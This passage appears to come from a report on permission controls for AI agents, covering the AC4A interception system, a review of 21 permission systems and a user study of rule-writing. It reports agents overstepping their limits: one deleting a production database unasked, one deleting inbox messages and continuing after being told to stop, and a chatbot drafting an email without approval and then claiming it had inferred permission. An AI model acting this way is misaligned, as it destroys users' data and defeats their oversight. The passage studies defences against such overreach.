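Such mistakes have already done damage. In 2026 a Cursor programming agent running Claude Opus deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. Qu and colleagues cite Jer Crane, who reported that the deletion took nine seconds. No confirmation prompt appeared, and the backups were lost too because they were on the same storage volume as the database. Asking first would have caused almost no inconvenience by comparison, and separate backups would have made the mistake far less harmful.

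### Enforcing a default

Telling an agent to ask first may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and kept going when she told it to stop. Several systems therefore enforce the default in separate software that the agent cannot overrule.

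*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that intercepts each request an agent makes to another program. A permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for July 2026. The system works out which permissions a request needs and lets it through only if the user has granted all of them. An agent told to find a free slot in a calendar therefore cannot create one by deleting a meeting unless the user has given it permission to change events.

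When the system denies a request, the agent's next step depends on which of four modes the user has chosen:

- In *Ask*, it requests the missing permission.
- In *Skip*, it suggests a way around the obstacle or asks how to proceed.
- In *Infer*, a language model works out which permission is missing and the user decides whether to grant it.
- In *YOLO*, a language model works out the permission and grants it without asking.

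Sharma and Grossman say plainly that the last mode offers no security beyond keeping a log. It turns default-deny into something close to default-allow.

AC4A also uses default-allow for parts of web pages. A configuration file lists the elements that need permission, and the agent can see everything else. This is practical because most of a page is headings, logos and menus. But if someone forgets to list an account balance, the agent will see it with no error message, which is the kind of unnoticed failure that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to avoid.

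Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions and tried out five commercial agents. They looked for systems that require little effort from users, define permissions formally and enforce them predictably. None of the 21 did all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

The commercial agents tended either to ask for permission constantly or to let another language model approve actions with little explanation. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for the remote browser it controlled. The default in such products is hard to state because a model decides case by case what the rules don't cover.

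### When users write the rules

Yan tested whether people could fill the gaps in advance. In the experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another saw only the actions that a language model referred to them. The last group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

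| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Write rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They blocked significantly fewer than the first group, but their difference from the second group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of their rules (114 of 140) were set to "ask", which left participants to decide case by case. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

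Why these participants approved so much is unclear. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but the experiment did not test this. Yan also recruited some of the group later than the others. Some approvals were sensible. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, even though nobody had requested it. Without that action, the approval rate was still 61% among people who had written rules and 32% among those asked to approve each action.

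These results affect the decision to ask, because the earlier calculation assumed that users always refuse forbidden actions. Suppose instead that they approve every permitted action and 40% of forbidden ones, about the rate at which Yan's first group approved unrequested actions. Asking about a forbidden action then does expected harm of 0.4 × 50 = 20, plus the 0.2 for the question itself. Asking is now better than refusing only if p is above 0.962, compared with 0.2 before, and acting without asking is best if p is above 0.993.

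This is too pessimistic if the user's approval is what makes an action permitted, as it usually is when people decide who may read their own bank records. It fits better when the person asked for approval does not set the policy, as when an employee clicks "approve" on a payment that the company forbids.
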